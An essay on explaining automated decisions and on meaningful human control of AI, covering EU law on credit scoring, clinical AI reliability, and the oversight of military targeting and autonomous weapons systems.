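| Articles 13 and 14 | The controller must tell people about automated decision-making, with "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. |
| Article 15 | People can ask for the same information, and for a copy of their own data. |
| Article 22(1) and (2) | People have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and where a law authorises the decision. |
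| Article 22(3) | Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can at least obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. |
| Recital 71 | Safeguards should include a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". |

The word "explanation" occurs only in the recital. Recitals guide the interpretation of a European law but are not binding by themselves. *Making Things Explainable vs Explaining* (Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani, 2021) points out that the word's omission from Article 22 left it unclear whether controllers had to explain individual decisions. Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to explanation, and that even if it did, the right would apply only to negative decisions that were solely automated and had legal or similarly significant effects.

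Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have changed this. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payments. SCHUFA produced its scores automatically but did not grant or refuse loans. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, it was doubtful whether a score could count as a "decision".

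The CJEU held that a SCHUFA credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when the bank "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the judges relied on the finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". They also feared a gap in protection if only the bank's final act counted. SCHUFA could have claimed that it had merely prepared the decision, and a bank that holds only a score can hardly explain how SCHUFA arrived at it. A loan officer's signature therefore does not by itself take a refusal outside Article 22, though how much a human reviewer must do to achieve that is a separate question.

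The CJEU settled what "meaningful information about the logic involved" means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a question the SCHUFA judgment had left open. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet claimed that trade secrecy protected its method and told her little more than that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

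An expert for the Viennese court wanted the company to disclose its mathematical formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the company's account. The CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result, mainly so that they can express their view and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step satisfies this right, because most people could not follow it. The company has to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The court added that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed.

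The words "actually applied" legally require an explanation to be faithful to how the model worked. A plausible account of CK's score would not be enough if the model had worked differently. The CJEU also held that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. It did not say what happens if a company cannot explain its own model, but the safest course would be not to use that model for such decisions.

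CK could not check for herself whether the explanation was faithful without the kind of detail the expert had asked for. If a company claims this detail is secret, the CJEU requires it to give the material to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. A country cannot make a blanket rule that trade secrets defeat such requests. So the affected person's right still depends in part on experts who can examine the system for her. Checking her own data is simpler, and the CJEU treats it as a separate right under Article 15. This is the right that would have uncovered the repaid car loan.

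### The AI Act and the 2026 changes

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right. People who suffer significant adverse effects from a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, so it covers decision support systems that fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

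Article 86 would probably not help the patient with the suspected tumour. It applies to a list of uses such as credit, employment and public benefits. Software that reads scans usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, and the Act deals with medical devices separately.

The high-risk rules for systems outside product regulation were due to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Omnibus package*. The EU adopted an amending law, the AI Omnibus, on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). It is less clear whether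 the delay affects Article 86. The article is in a section on remedies, separate from the high-risk duties, but it depends on the Act's classification of systems as high-risk.

A second proposal, the Data Omnibus, would amend the GDPR. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the European Commission's version would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states appear to have resisted this change. In spring 2026, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that their first draft compromise had dropped it. The proposal was still before the Council and the European Parliament in mid-July, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026), so Article 22 had not yet changed.

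### What a patient needs to know before consenting

A patient can veto a decision in a way that a loan applicant cannot, because a doctor normally needs her informed consent to treat her. If software contributed to a recommendation of brain surgery, people disagree about whether she needs to know how the model reached its output or only its risks and error rates.

The argument for telling a patient about risks and error rates is that she has to weigh them when she decides. Patients already consent to surgery based on a pathologist's diagnosis without hearing how the pathologist recognises a malignant cell, which the pathologist might struggle to explain. Which pixels raised the software's score makes no difference to the patient's choice, but it may matter a great deal to her that the software raises a false alarm in one healthy person out of twenty.

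Some members of the public seem to agree. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier British study in which citizens' juries, groups of ordinary people who hear expert evidence over several days, compared accuracy with explainability. The juries valued accuracy more in healthcare, but not in the non-medical situations they considered. This is evidence about what people prefer when they have to choose, but it does not establish what valid consent requires.

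The argument for telling a patient more than the odds is that odds alone can mislead. Suppose the software ranks treatments by expected survival, but the patient cares more about keeping her speech. Unless someone tells her what the ranking measures, she may take it for advice about what is best for her. The average error rate may also be wrong for her. If the developer trained and tested the software on people who had never had brain surgery, its record is weak evidence of how accurate it will be for someone who has. How much this matters depends partly on her relationship with her doctor, since a patient who leaves the decision to the doctor can manage with less information than one who wants to make it herself.

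These examples show that the patient needs to know what the software was designed to achieve, who it was tested on, and how much the recommendation depends on it. None of this requires explaining how the model reached its output. The doctor, who has looked at the scan, can usually give the medical reasons, such as a mass with swelling around it. The case is harder if the doctor's only reason for surgery is the score. The patient can perhaps still give informed consent, as people do when they join a trial of an unproven drug, but only if the doctor tells her that the score is the only reason.

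### False control and misplaced blame

In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) accept that responsible use of these systems requires explanations, but warn that explanations can harm the people who receive them. An explanation can make people think they understand and control a system when they do not. If a bank tells an applicant that she lacks collateral and she has no way to get any, she cannot act on the explanation.

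Once people seem to have control, others may hold them responsible. The bank in the income example could answer a complaint by pointing out that it had told the applicant exactly what to change. If she is still poor a year later, the second refusal begins to look like her own failure, and nobody asks whether £45,000 was a sensible threshold. Lima and colleagues add that developers choose what an explanation contains, so they can choose one that draws attention away from their own role. They see a similar danger in discrimination cases under American employment law, where the burden of proof lies with the victim. If an employer's explanations seem to let rejected applicants prove discrimination, failing to prove it may look like the applicants' own fault.

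The warning about false understanding is better supported than the one about blame. Lima and colleagues cite studies in which people, including some with a background in AI, misused explanations, but the claim that blame then moves to the affected person is mainly their own inference. An explanation can also move blame away from that person. When Australians learned how the government had calculated their debts, the government was plainly at fault.

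Inferring blame from control is also a mistake in most of these cases. An applicant who hears the reasons after the refusal meets neither of Matthias's conditions for responsibility, because she did not know the reasons when the bank decided and could not choose which model it used. She may have some responsibility for what she does next, but not for the bank's threshold.

Lima and colleagues recommend that developers ask at the outset whether a system needs explanations, prefer models that people can follow from the start, and test explanations on those who will receive them. They also want binding regulation, because they expect companies to use voluntary explanations to avoid it. A right to explanation that leaves each person to find the bank's mistakes alone gives her a good deal of unpaid work, and those with the least time or education will get the least from it. Vredenburgh's free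 experts would help with this.

### Whether contesting a decision is a form of control

Robbins would still deny that any of this puts the software under human control, because the bank has already acted on the output by the time the applicant complains. Robbins treats the chance to contest a decision as a separate good.

However, Robbins's own description of control includes challenging an output. If a complaint obliges someone at the bank to review the refusal, and that person can reverse it, the applicant has helped to determine the outcome. She may well have done more to determine it than a loan officer who approves whatever the software recommends. The patient has even more power, because although she cannot change the diagnosis, she can refuse the surgery before anyone acts on the software's output.

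Whether a challenge gives the affected person control over a decision depends on when it comes and what it can change. A bank that refused a loan can still grant it a month later. Someone who lost her home over a mistaken welfare debt may get only money back, which remedies the harm but gives her no control over the decision that caused it. People in a building that an army has selected as a target normally have no opportunity to object.

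An explanation also does little for an applicant when the bank has applied its rule correctly but the rule does not suit the case. In five workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States, Woodruff and colleagues found that participants valued what the researchers call "negotiability", being able to go beyond formal criteria and work flexibly around the system. An applicant with an irregular but reliable income may understand the bank's rule and still need a person with the authority to make an exception.

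Robbins's argument is stronger for people who never complain. An applicant who receives a plausible reason and does not suspect a mistake in her file will probably accept the refusal. A bank that relied on complaints to find its errors would leave most of its refusals unexamined.

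## The view that tested reliability matters more than explanation

Testing can catch mistakes that nobody complains about. A hospital can run its tumour software on thousands of old scans for which a biopsy later settled the diagnosis, and count how often the software was right. Some writers think that a good enough result entitles a radiologist to rely on the software, even if nobody can explain its individual outputs. People would then control an opaque system mainly by choosing which tasks to give it, testing it on those tasks and withdrawing it if it began to fail.

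Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether tested reliability matters more than explanation in medicine, and no trend towards either side over time. They describe the philosopher Alex London as a figurehead of the camp that puts accuracy first.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

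London's argument rests on how little doctors often know about causes. Engineers can explain why a bridge will bear its load because they understand the forces involved. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies people's moods. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues, 2022) adds the example of general anaesthesia, which doctors used routinely for many years without knowing exactly how it causes loss of consciousness.

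Doctors have also relied on explanations that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, which removes far more tissue than the alternatives, because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. The theory was plausible, but clinical trials eventually showed that it was false. London concludes that careful testing is a better guide than theory when causal knowledge is this incomplete. He also thinks that choosing an understandable system over a more accurate one will harm some patients.

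That harm occurs only if the understandable system is less accurate, and studies that Buijsman cites suggest that it often is not. A critic quoted by Blackman and Veerapen says that many of the most powerful-looking models score well because they overfit, meaning that they have learned quirks of the test data that will not recur in practice.

Another critic objects to the comparison with lithium. A doctor who prescribes lithium knows which facts about the patient she is weighing, so she can hold back if the patient is much older than anyone in the trials, but she does not know which facts the software used. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can still compare the patient with the people whose data the developer used. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues give the example of software that classifies ovarian cysts as benign or malignant from images alone. A doctor who knows that it does not use age,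 menopause or family history can take them into account without understanding how the network works.

Doctors seem to want this sort of information. In surveys that Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues cite, physicians asked which features the model used, what setting it was designed for and how uncertain its outputs were. But doctors in another study wanted fuller explanations when the model contradicted their judgment. Herbert had the same difficulty, and a description of the data would not have resolved it.

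### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of why a good record justifies belief. On this theory, which they call computational reliabilism, a doctor is justified in believing a result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if she cannot follow that process. They imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Four sorts of evidence could show that it is reliable:

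- Its developers have checked its calculations against known solutions and its outputs against experimental data.
- They have established that its results reflect core features of the model and not some accident of how they built it.
- The methods behind it have a history of success.
- Experts have examined and endorsed it.

Durán and Jongsma would count a method for explaining the model as further evidence, but not as enough by itself, because, like Robbins, they think the method may be just as opaque as the model.

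The theory does not specify how reliable a system has to be. Its formal version is only the claim that a reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable process that has been lucky so far. A program that got 70 per cent of chemotherapy doses right could meet this condition, but no hospital should use it. The acceptable error rate depends on how much harm a mistake does and how well doctors would do without the software.

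Durán and Jongsma also argue that a trustworthy result does not determine what to do. Suppose software detects a raised risk that a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to be safe. Another thinks it safer to wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both doctors can trust the software completely and still disagree. Durán and Jongsma therefore want to keep a human in the loop, but in a different role from the one Robbins describes. That person decides what to do about the result and does not have to judge how the software reached it.

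They think she can be responsible for that decision, just as doctors are responsible for using MRI scanners whose inner workings they do not fully understand. This is plausible if she knows the relevant risks. A radiologist who knows that the software misses one tumour in fifty accepts that risk when she relies on it. But Herbert could not have learned from an overall accuracy figure that his software was biased against Black women. Someone would have had to test how it ranked them compared with similar applicants.

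### When an explanation reassures too much

Some sceptics argue that explaining a single output can make matters worse. Marzyeh Ghassemi and her co-authors made this case in a 2021 paper quoted in Communications of the ACM. Highlighting part of a chest X-ray or brain scan does not tell the doctor which feature in that area the model used. People tend to assume that it used whatever they would have used themselves, so they may overlook its mistakes. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding" in another article from that period, summarised in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*.

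Researchers have rarely tested whether doctors can rely on such explanations. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, describes current methods as unstable and insufficiently tested in clinical settings, although people often use them to restore confidence in a system. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, another 2026 review, found that none of the studies it examined that applied LIME, SHAP and similar methods to kidney disease had thoroughly checked with clinicians whether the explanations were accurate and useful.

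This is a good reason to test explanations, but it does not rule out that doctors would benefit from one that passed. Ghassemi herself thinks explanations can help people audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk she gave. An auditor who looks at a thousand heat maps may notice that the hospital's printed name is highlighted in most of them, a pattern that a radiologist looking at a single map may miss.

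### Whether people meet the same standard

Human experts often cannot explain their judgments either. Durán and Jongsma cite Zerilli and colleagues, who reject the assumptions that AI should be more transparent than people who make the same decisions and that anyone can effectively inspect how people decide. A radiologist may say that a mass had an irregular edge, but nobody can verify that the edge convinced her. A hospital seems to apply a double standard if it accepts her judgment but rejects software for being opaque even when the software has a better record.

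One reply is that a radiologist's colleague can question her. He can ask whether she would say the same if the patient had once had surgery there, and she can look again. He also shares her training, so he has a fair idea of what she is likely to notice and miss. He can often reasonably assume that she saw what he would have seen, but Ghassemi and her co-authors warn against making that assumption about software. A fault in a popular program can also affect patients in hundreds of hospitals at once, whereas a radiologist's blind spot affects her own patients.

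These differences justify stricter tests for software than for people. They support requiring explanations only if the explanations allow similar questioning, and a heat map cannot be used to find out what it would have shown if the patient had had surgery. An analyst who can change the input and run the software again comes closer to that kind of questioning.

### Wood's case against relying on explanations in combat

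The International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense treat explainability as a key factor in using autonomous weapons responsibly. But Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that people overrate the value of explainability on the battlefield.

Wood points out that many autonomous weapons contain no AI. For decades, armed forces have had missiles that home in on the radio signals of radar stations, and missile defences that identify threats mainly by speed and heading. Soldiers need to be able to predict what such a weapon will do where they plan to use it, but they don't need an explanation method for it. Even an opaque system may be acceptable if its task leaves little room for ethical mistakes. Wood's example is the AI pilots that have outperformed humans in some aspects of dogfighting. He thinks combat between fighter jets carries much less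 risk of attacking the wrong target.

If nobody is watching a weapon operate, nobody can read its explanations during the mission. An operator could ask beforehand for an explanation of each decision the weapon might make, but those decisions may depend on the angle of approach, the temperature and the light. A list of these explanations would be either too long to use or too short to cover the situations the weapon meets. Wood does not think this makes the weapon dangerously unpredictable. Nobody can say exactly what a drone or a soldier will do in a network of unmapped tunnels, because nobody knows what is in them. He thinks people should instead ask what the drone will do in a given situation.

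When a person does supervise the weapon, time is short. A brief explanation may omit what the system got wrong, and someone who has seen the system perform well many times may mistake the explanation for a justification. A full explanation takes longer to read than combat allows, and understanding it may require a computer scientist's training. Wood thinks explanations are most valuable to engineers, who can use them to correct a system during development or to find out why it made a mistake on a mission.

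Wood thinks the supervisor needs long experience with the particular system. He compares her to the handler of a military assault dog. The handler cannot read the dog's mind, but after training with it she can usually predict what it will do and recognise the situations in which it may misbehave. An animal psychologist might be better at explaining the dog's behaviour but worse at predicting it. Wood can distinguish at least six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy. One kind means Buddy knows there is food nearby, and Wood has to put him on the lead at once in case the food is poisonous. Wood could tell a stranger that this sniffing is faster and more frantic than usual, but the stranger would not know how Buddy usually sniffs.

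Wood worries that explanations could encourage armies to neglect this kind of training. Commanders might assume that a soldier trained on one system could switch to another, or that anyone who read the explanations attentively could operate either. Armies would then treat explainability as a formality, and soldiers would lack the familiarity they need to notice a suspicious explanation. Wood is predicting how armies will behave and does not cite one that has cut training for this reason.

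Wood's main historical case is from 1988, when the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system was not opaque in principle, and Wood argues that explaining how it worked would not have addressed the problem. He attributes the disaster to failures of teamwork between the crew, the system and other units, and cites a judgment that the crew were overconfident in the system and had a poor interface. The case supports his emphasis on training but is weaker evidence against explanations. People use an interface to find out what a system has detected, so a clear statement of the evidence might have helped.

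The comparison with dogs also has limits. A handler sees her dog's mistakes and learns from them, but an officer who approves buildings from a list may never find out which ones had a military use. She could use the software for years without getting better at predicting its errors. An update can also suddenly change how the software behaves. And while experience may teach her that it overrates buildings with many visitors, she still needs information about a particular building to learn that it has a clinic on the ground floor. Wood's argument is therefore more convincing for a weapon with a narrow task, such as intercepting missiles, than for software that nominates buildings.

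Wood also assumes that armies act in good faith and set their systems to err toward missing real targets rather than attacking the wrong ones. Someone who doubted this would want outsiders to examine the systems, and those outsiders might need explanations even if the soldiers did not.

### What an unexplained alert did for dispatchers

The software that checks emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest is a useful test of this view. Robbins thinks it needs no explanation. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes how it works. Its developers trained it on recorded calls to the emergency dispatch centre in Copenhagen. One neural network transcribes the caller's speech, and a classifier uses the result to predict whether the patient is in cardiac arrest. The software doesn't explain its predictions, and a dispatcher who stopped to read an explanation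 would delay resuscitation.

In the figures Robbins cites, the software was faster and more accurate than the dispatchers. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of whether the software's alerts helped dispatchers recognise more cardiac arrests. When the software flagged a call, chance determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. The main outcome was the share of confirmed arrests that dispatchers recognised, which was 93.1 per cent with alerts and 90.5 per cent without. The difference was not statistically significant.

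The alerts did not clearly change how often dispatchers recognised cardiac arrests. Dispatchers already identified about nine in ten of these arrests unaided, which left little room for improvement. They may also have doubted the alerts. No group in the trial received explanations, so it is unknown whether an explanation would have persuaded them or only slowed them down.

The result supports the criticism, reported by Blackman and Veerapen, that accurate software does not automatically lead to better care, because people respond to its outputs differently from their own judgments. London can accept this, since he wants hospitals to compare a system with standard care in trials that measure real benefits to patients before they adopt it. But those trials have to measure how well dispatchers do with the software, because its accuracy on recorded calls does not show whether alerts save lives.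 Hospitals could test explanations in the same way, by giving them to only some dispatchers.

### The exceptional case

The main objection to relying on average accuracy is that the patient in front of the doctor may be an exception. Suppose a hospital has tested its tumour software on 1,000 scans, with these results:

| Patients | Scans | Correct results | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had brain surgery before | 40 | 24 | 60% |
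| No earlier brain surgery | 960 | 926 | 96% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

A radiologist who knows only the overall figure will trust the software far too much when she reads the scan of someone who has had surgery. Defenders of testing can reply that the hospital should report the figure for each group separately and tell her not to use the software on these patients. They can add that an explanation might not have helped, because a system can give a rational-looking explanation for a wrong answer, as Blackman and Veerapen point out.

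This reply works for groups that somebody thought to test. It helps less with an unusual combination of conditions that occurs in only two patients a year, because there are too few scans to calculate a meaningful error rate. The radiologist then has to judge the scan herself.

Testing can also miss a fault that affects many patients. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues describe a model, reported by Caruana and co-authors, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave people with asthma unusually low scores. In the hospital records, patients with asthma did die less often, because doctors tended to send them straight to intensive care. The scores would therefore have looked accurate in a test against similar records. But the developers wanted to use them to decide whom to admit, and the model would have recommended sending some of the most vulnerable patients home.

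London responds that the scores were accurate for the risk of death under usual care, and that a hospital should use a system only for the exact decision it has been tested on. This is sensible, but directly testing the admission decision would have meant sending asthmatic patients home to see how many died. People could find the fault safely only by noticing what the model had learned about asthma and knowing how doctors treat it. The developers needed that understanding before the hospital used the model on any patient. A doctor who saw one low score would have been much less likely to spot the problem.

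### When conditions change

A system can also fail because people use it in conditions that differ from those in the tests. One critic quoted by Blackman and Veerapen describes software for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, that had surpassed specialists during training. In a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that the software could not grade. The critic argues that drug trial results carry over to ordinary practice more readily than test results for such software, which may perform much worse in another hospital in the same city. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge the problem and note that Watson for Oncology, a program that recommends cancer treatments, differed in reliability between hospitals in New York and Copenhagen.

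Blackman and Veerapen reply that this is a weakness of the software and its training data, which people can detect if the developer is open about how it built and tested the system. Explaining an output does not make the software work in a new setting. They are right when the differences between the old and new settings are obvious. For example, Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues mention software that distinguishes moles from melanomas very well if the pictures are good. A doctor who knows this can ignore its result for a blurred picture.

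Gradual changes are harder to notice. If a hospital replaces its scanner or begins to treat older patients, the software may become less accurate while the radiologist's screen looks the same. London recommends regular audits, but an audit requires known outcomes, which a hospital can get from biopsies but an army often cannot get. An army's enemy also has a strong reason to change its behavior once it works out what the software looks for.

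Even in the hospital, somebody has to collect the biopsy results, compare them with the original tests and have the authority to switch the software off. A radiologist cannot do all of this between scans.

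## The view that control belongs to the whole organisation

Whether a radiologist can control the tumour software depends in large part on decisions made before she opens a scan. The developer has chosen the training scans, and the hospital's managers have decided how many scans she reads in a shift and whether anyone compares her reports with later biopsies. Some writers conclude that control depends on all of these people, and that an explanation on the radiologist's screen reaches too few of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the most developed version of this view in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They treat the software, the people around it and the rules those people work under as one system, which must meet two conditions to count as controlled.

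### Tracking and tracing

Both conditions come from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They hold that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. Someone whose agoraphobia stops him from going outside to rescue a stranger does not meet the first requirement, and someone who acts after brainwashing does not meet the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply these requirements to people and machines working together.

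They call their first condition tracking. The system must "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. It must register the facts that matter, and its behaviour must change if those facts or people's reasons change. The software need not understand anything. To test for tracking, they ask what would have happened if things had been different, an approach they adapt from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In their example, a program distinguishes photographs of wolves from huskies without a mistake, but only because the wolves in its training pictures mostly stood in snow. It would call a husky in the snow a wolf, so it is not tracking the difference between the animals.

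The relevant reasons don't have to be those of the person operating the machine. A self-driving car should follow traffic law even if its passenger disagrees with the law. People can also achieve tracking by changing the surroundings, for example by giving self-driving cars a separate lane if they cannot cope with cyclists.

The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also realise that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. She need not be present when something goes wrong. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. A pilot should check before take-off whether the aircraft's collision-avoidance system will let him do what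 he ought to do. Since he can't inspect everything himself, he relies on engineers and mechanics, and if they fail him, the responsibility may trace back to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven infer that designers have a duty to make such checks possible for users.

A system can meet both conditions and still behave wrongly. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has control of the weapon, which is why she is guilty of the attack.

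### Approval without control, and control without approval

In a hypothetical case, a radiologist approves every output of the tumour software, but the score depends partly on the hospital's name printed on the image. She has forty scans to read before lunch and nearly always agrees with the software. The developer knows the software does badly on scans from other hospitals but expects radiologists to catch the errors. The radiologist assumes the hospital has tested it. Tracking fails because the software responds to the wrong thing, and tracing fails because nobody both knows the software's limits and feels responsible for them.

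The same hospital could use the software differently, to move scans with high scores to the front of the radiologists' queue, and keep control without approving individual outputs. The head of radiology has seen how the software performs on each scanner, excludes patients who have had brain surgery and limits how long any scan can wait. She knows she will have to answer for delays. The order of the queue then follows the doctors' own reason for hurrying, and responsibility for it can be traced to her.

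The officer with thirty seconds per building is in much the same position as the overworked radiologist. But part of the targeting system could run without approval and still be under control. For example, army lawyers could keep a list of clinics and schools, and the software could remove any nominated building on that list. The removals would follow the lawyers' reasons, and the commander who ordered the arrangement could answer for it if she knew how incomplete the list was.

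Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote in 2018 that existing weapon systems could not follow the reasoning that the law of war requires, so a system that began attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment would be out of control. They left open whether later weapons could stay under control if armies restricted them to suitable operations.

### Setting the limits before launch

Wood, who doubts that explanations help soldiers in combat, thinks that armies can already do this with some weapons. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood, 2026) describes an anti-tank weapon that recognises its targets by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are at home and enemy tanks are still out. She can also set it to switch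 off after an hour, or to attack only when several sensors agree.

Wood borrows a distinction between the policy loop, in which people set a weapon's rules, and the firing loop, in which the weapon carries them out. He argues that meaningful control requires people only in the policy loop. Requiring people to direct each attack, as Article 36 demands, would also rule out existing missile defences. On his account, the explanation that matters is an explanation of the weapon's limits, and the commander needs it while planning, when she still has time to use it.

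This works best if the commander can predict what the weapon will encounter. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, give the example of Israel's Harpy NG, which can circle for up to nine hours in search of enemy radars while civilians may come into the area. They want a high level of human control over targeting by default, with exceptions for particular weapons only if states agree on them. Wood could answer that the commander should shorten the flight, but in a city even a short flight may bring unexpected situations that no rule covers. Wood excludes weapons that go on learning in the field, so his argument does not cover machines like Matthias's lift.

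Wood rejects the tracking condition, at least as a demand on the machine. In his example, he sets his office thermostat to 72°F and forgets that a visiting colleague has a medical condition and will fall ill if the room is too cold. The thermostat cannot respond to this moral reason, but Wood says it is still under his control and he has used it carelessly. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply tracking to people and machines together. They could say that Wood and his thermostat jointly failed to respond to the colleague's needs and that the failure traces back to Wood, so both sides would hold him responsible.

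Wood's distinction between systems that extend a person's will and systems to which people offload it is more worrying for the building case. The commander who launches the anti-tank weapon must first decide what it should attack and consider what might go wrong. An officer who uses a decision support system typically sees the recommendation before she has formed a view, and may come to trust it more than herself. Wood concludes that such an officer can lack control even though a human makes every decision to strike. He accepts that training and design can prevent this. Presumably a commander can also offload much of her judgment, by launching a weapon on the manufacturer's default settings.

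### What the control is for

An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) complains that "meaningful" is too vague to be of practical use and proposes "mindful" control, based on deliberate and conscious judgment. That describes the state of mind an officer should be in, but she would still not know what information to ask for. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, suggests a more useful remedy, which is to state the purpose of the control first. She identifies five purposes, and argues that each affects where in a system's life people should exercise control and what they need explained. Applied to the tumour software, her account looks roughly like this:

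| Purpose | Where control belongs | Who needs an explanation | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and precision | Wherever it reduces errors, usually when the hospital puts the software to use | The radiologist | The common ways in which it fails, so that she knows when not to trust it |
| Responsibility and accountability | With whoever has a clear assignment to answer for it | The person responsible, and anyone who reviews the decision | Enough to justify relying on it; for the reviewer, why it flagged this scan |
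| Morality and dignity | With a person who makes the final decision | The doctor who decides, for instance, to end treatment | The medical considerations, so that she can make the judgment herself |
| Democratic engagement and consent | Partly with the people affected | The patient | Enough about the process to agree, refuse or challenge the result |
| Institutional stability | Wherever the public can see it | Patients in general | Who supervises the software |

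The explanations for dignity and stability are inferences, since Davidovic describes the control that these two purposes require but not the explanation.

The purposes can conflict. If trials showed that the software missed fewer tumours by itself than with a radiologist who sometimes overruled it, safety would give the hospital no reason to keep her involved. Davidovic thinks that if safety is the only aim, evidence alone should settle where the human belongs. But some people would object to leaving a decision about the end of a life to software, however accurate it was, and the patient might refuse treatment that no doctor had considered.

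Responsibility and accountability also differ in the explanation they require, although Davidovic lists them together. If the law made the hospital pay for any harm regardless of fault, nobody would need an explanation to settle who pays. Moral blame requires more, because a person who has no justified belief about the software may have an excuse. Accountability sometimes requires only knowing why the decision went one way and not the other, and Davidovic thinks a method like LIME might provide this. That is too optimistic if the reviewer wants to check whether the reasons were fair, because a linear approximation can misstate them, as in April's case.

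Stability is the weakest of the five purposes. Davidovic notes that an institution may want only the appearance of control, because this appearance builds trust, and leaves open whether that is a good reason. A hospital that advertised a radiologist's check it knew to be meaningless would mislead patients when asking for their consent.

### Who in the organisation needs what explained

If control belongs to the whole organisation, designers and users have to explain things to each other. Designers need doctors or officers to explain what the output will be used for and which considerations matter in their field. The developers of the pneumonia model, for example, needed to know how doctors treated patients with asthma. Designers also need reports of errors once the system is in use.

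For a commander, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use a list by Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal. Before using an autonomous weapon, she would have to consider:

- its range, accuracy and explosive power compared with a human-operated weapon, given the civilians nearby
- whether it can comply with the law in that particular place
- how much supervision the mission calls for
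- whether her staff could deactivate it at once
- whether the enemy could tamper with it or take it over
- how well its operators are trained

None of these questions is about why the weapon selected a particular target. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* adds that a commander can understand a weapon well and still lose control because she trusts it too much or knows too little about the surroundings. An explanation of the software would not include information about the surroundings, such as who lives next to the target.

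Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions suggest what hospital managers, auditors and regulators need, although neither author sets this out. A manager decides whether to buy the software, when to withdraw it and how much time radiologists get. She needs to know how the software performed on patients like the hospital's own, and what radiologists must do to maintain that performance. Because tracking has to be verifiable, auditors need enough access to find out for themselves what the software responds to, rather than relying on the developer's description. A regulator decides whether a product should be on the market, so it needs the evidence for each intended use and an account of who will be responsible for what.

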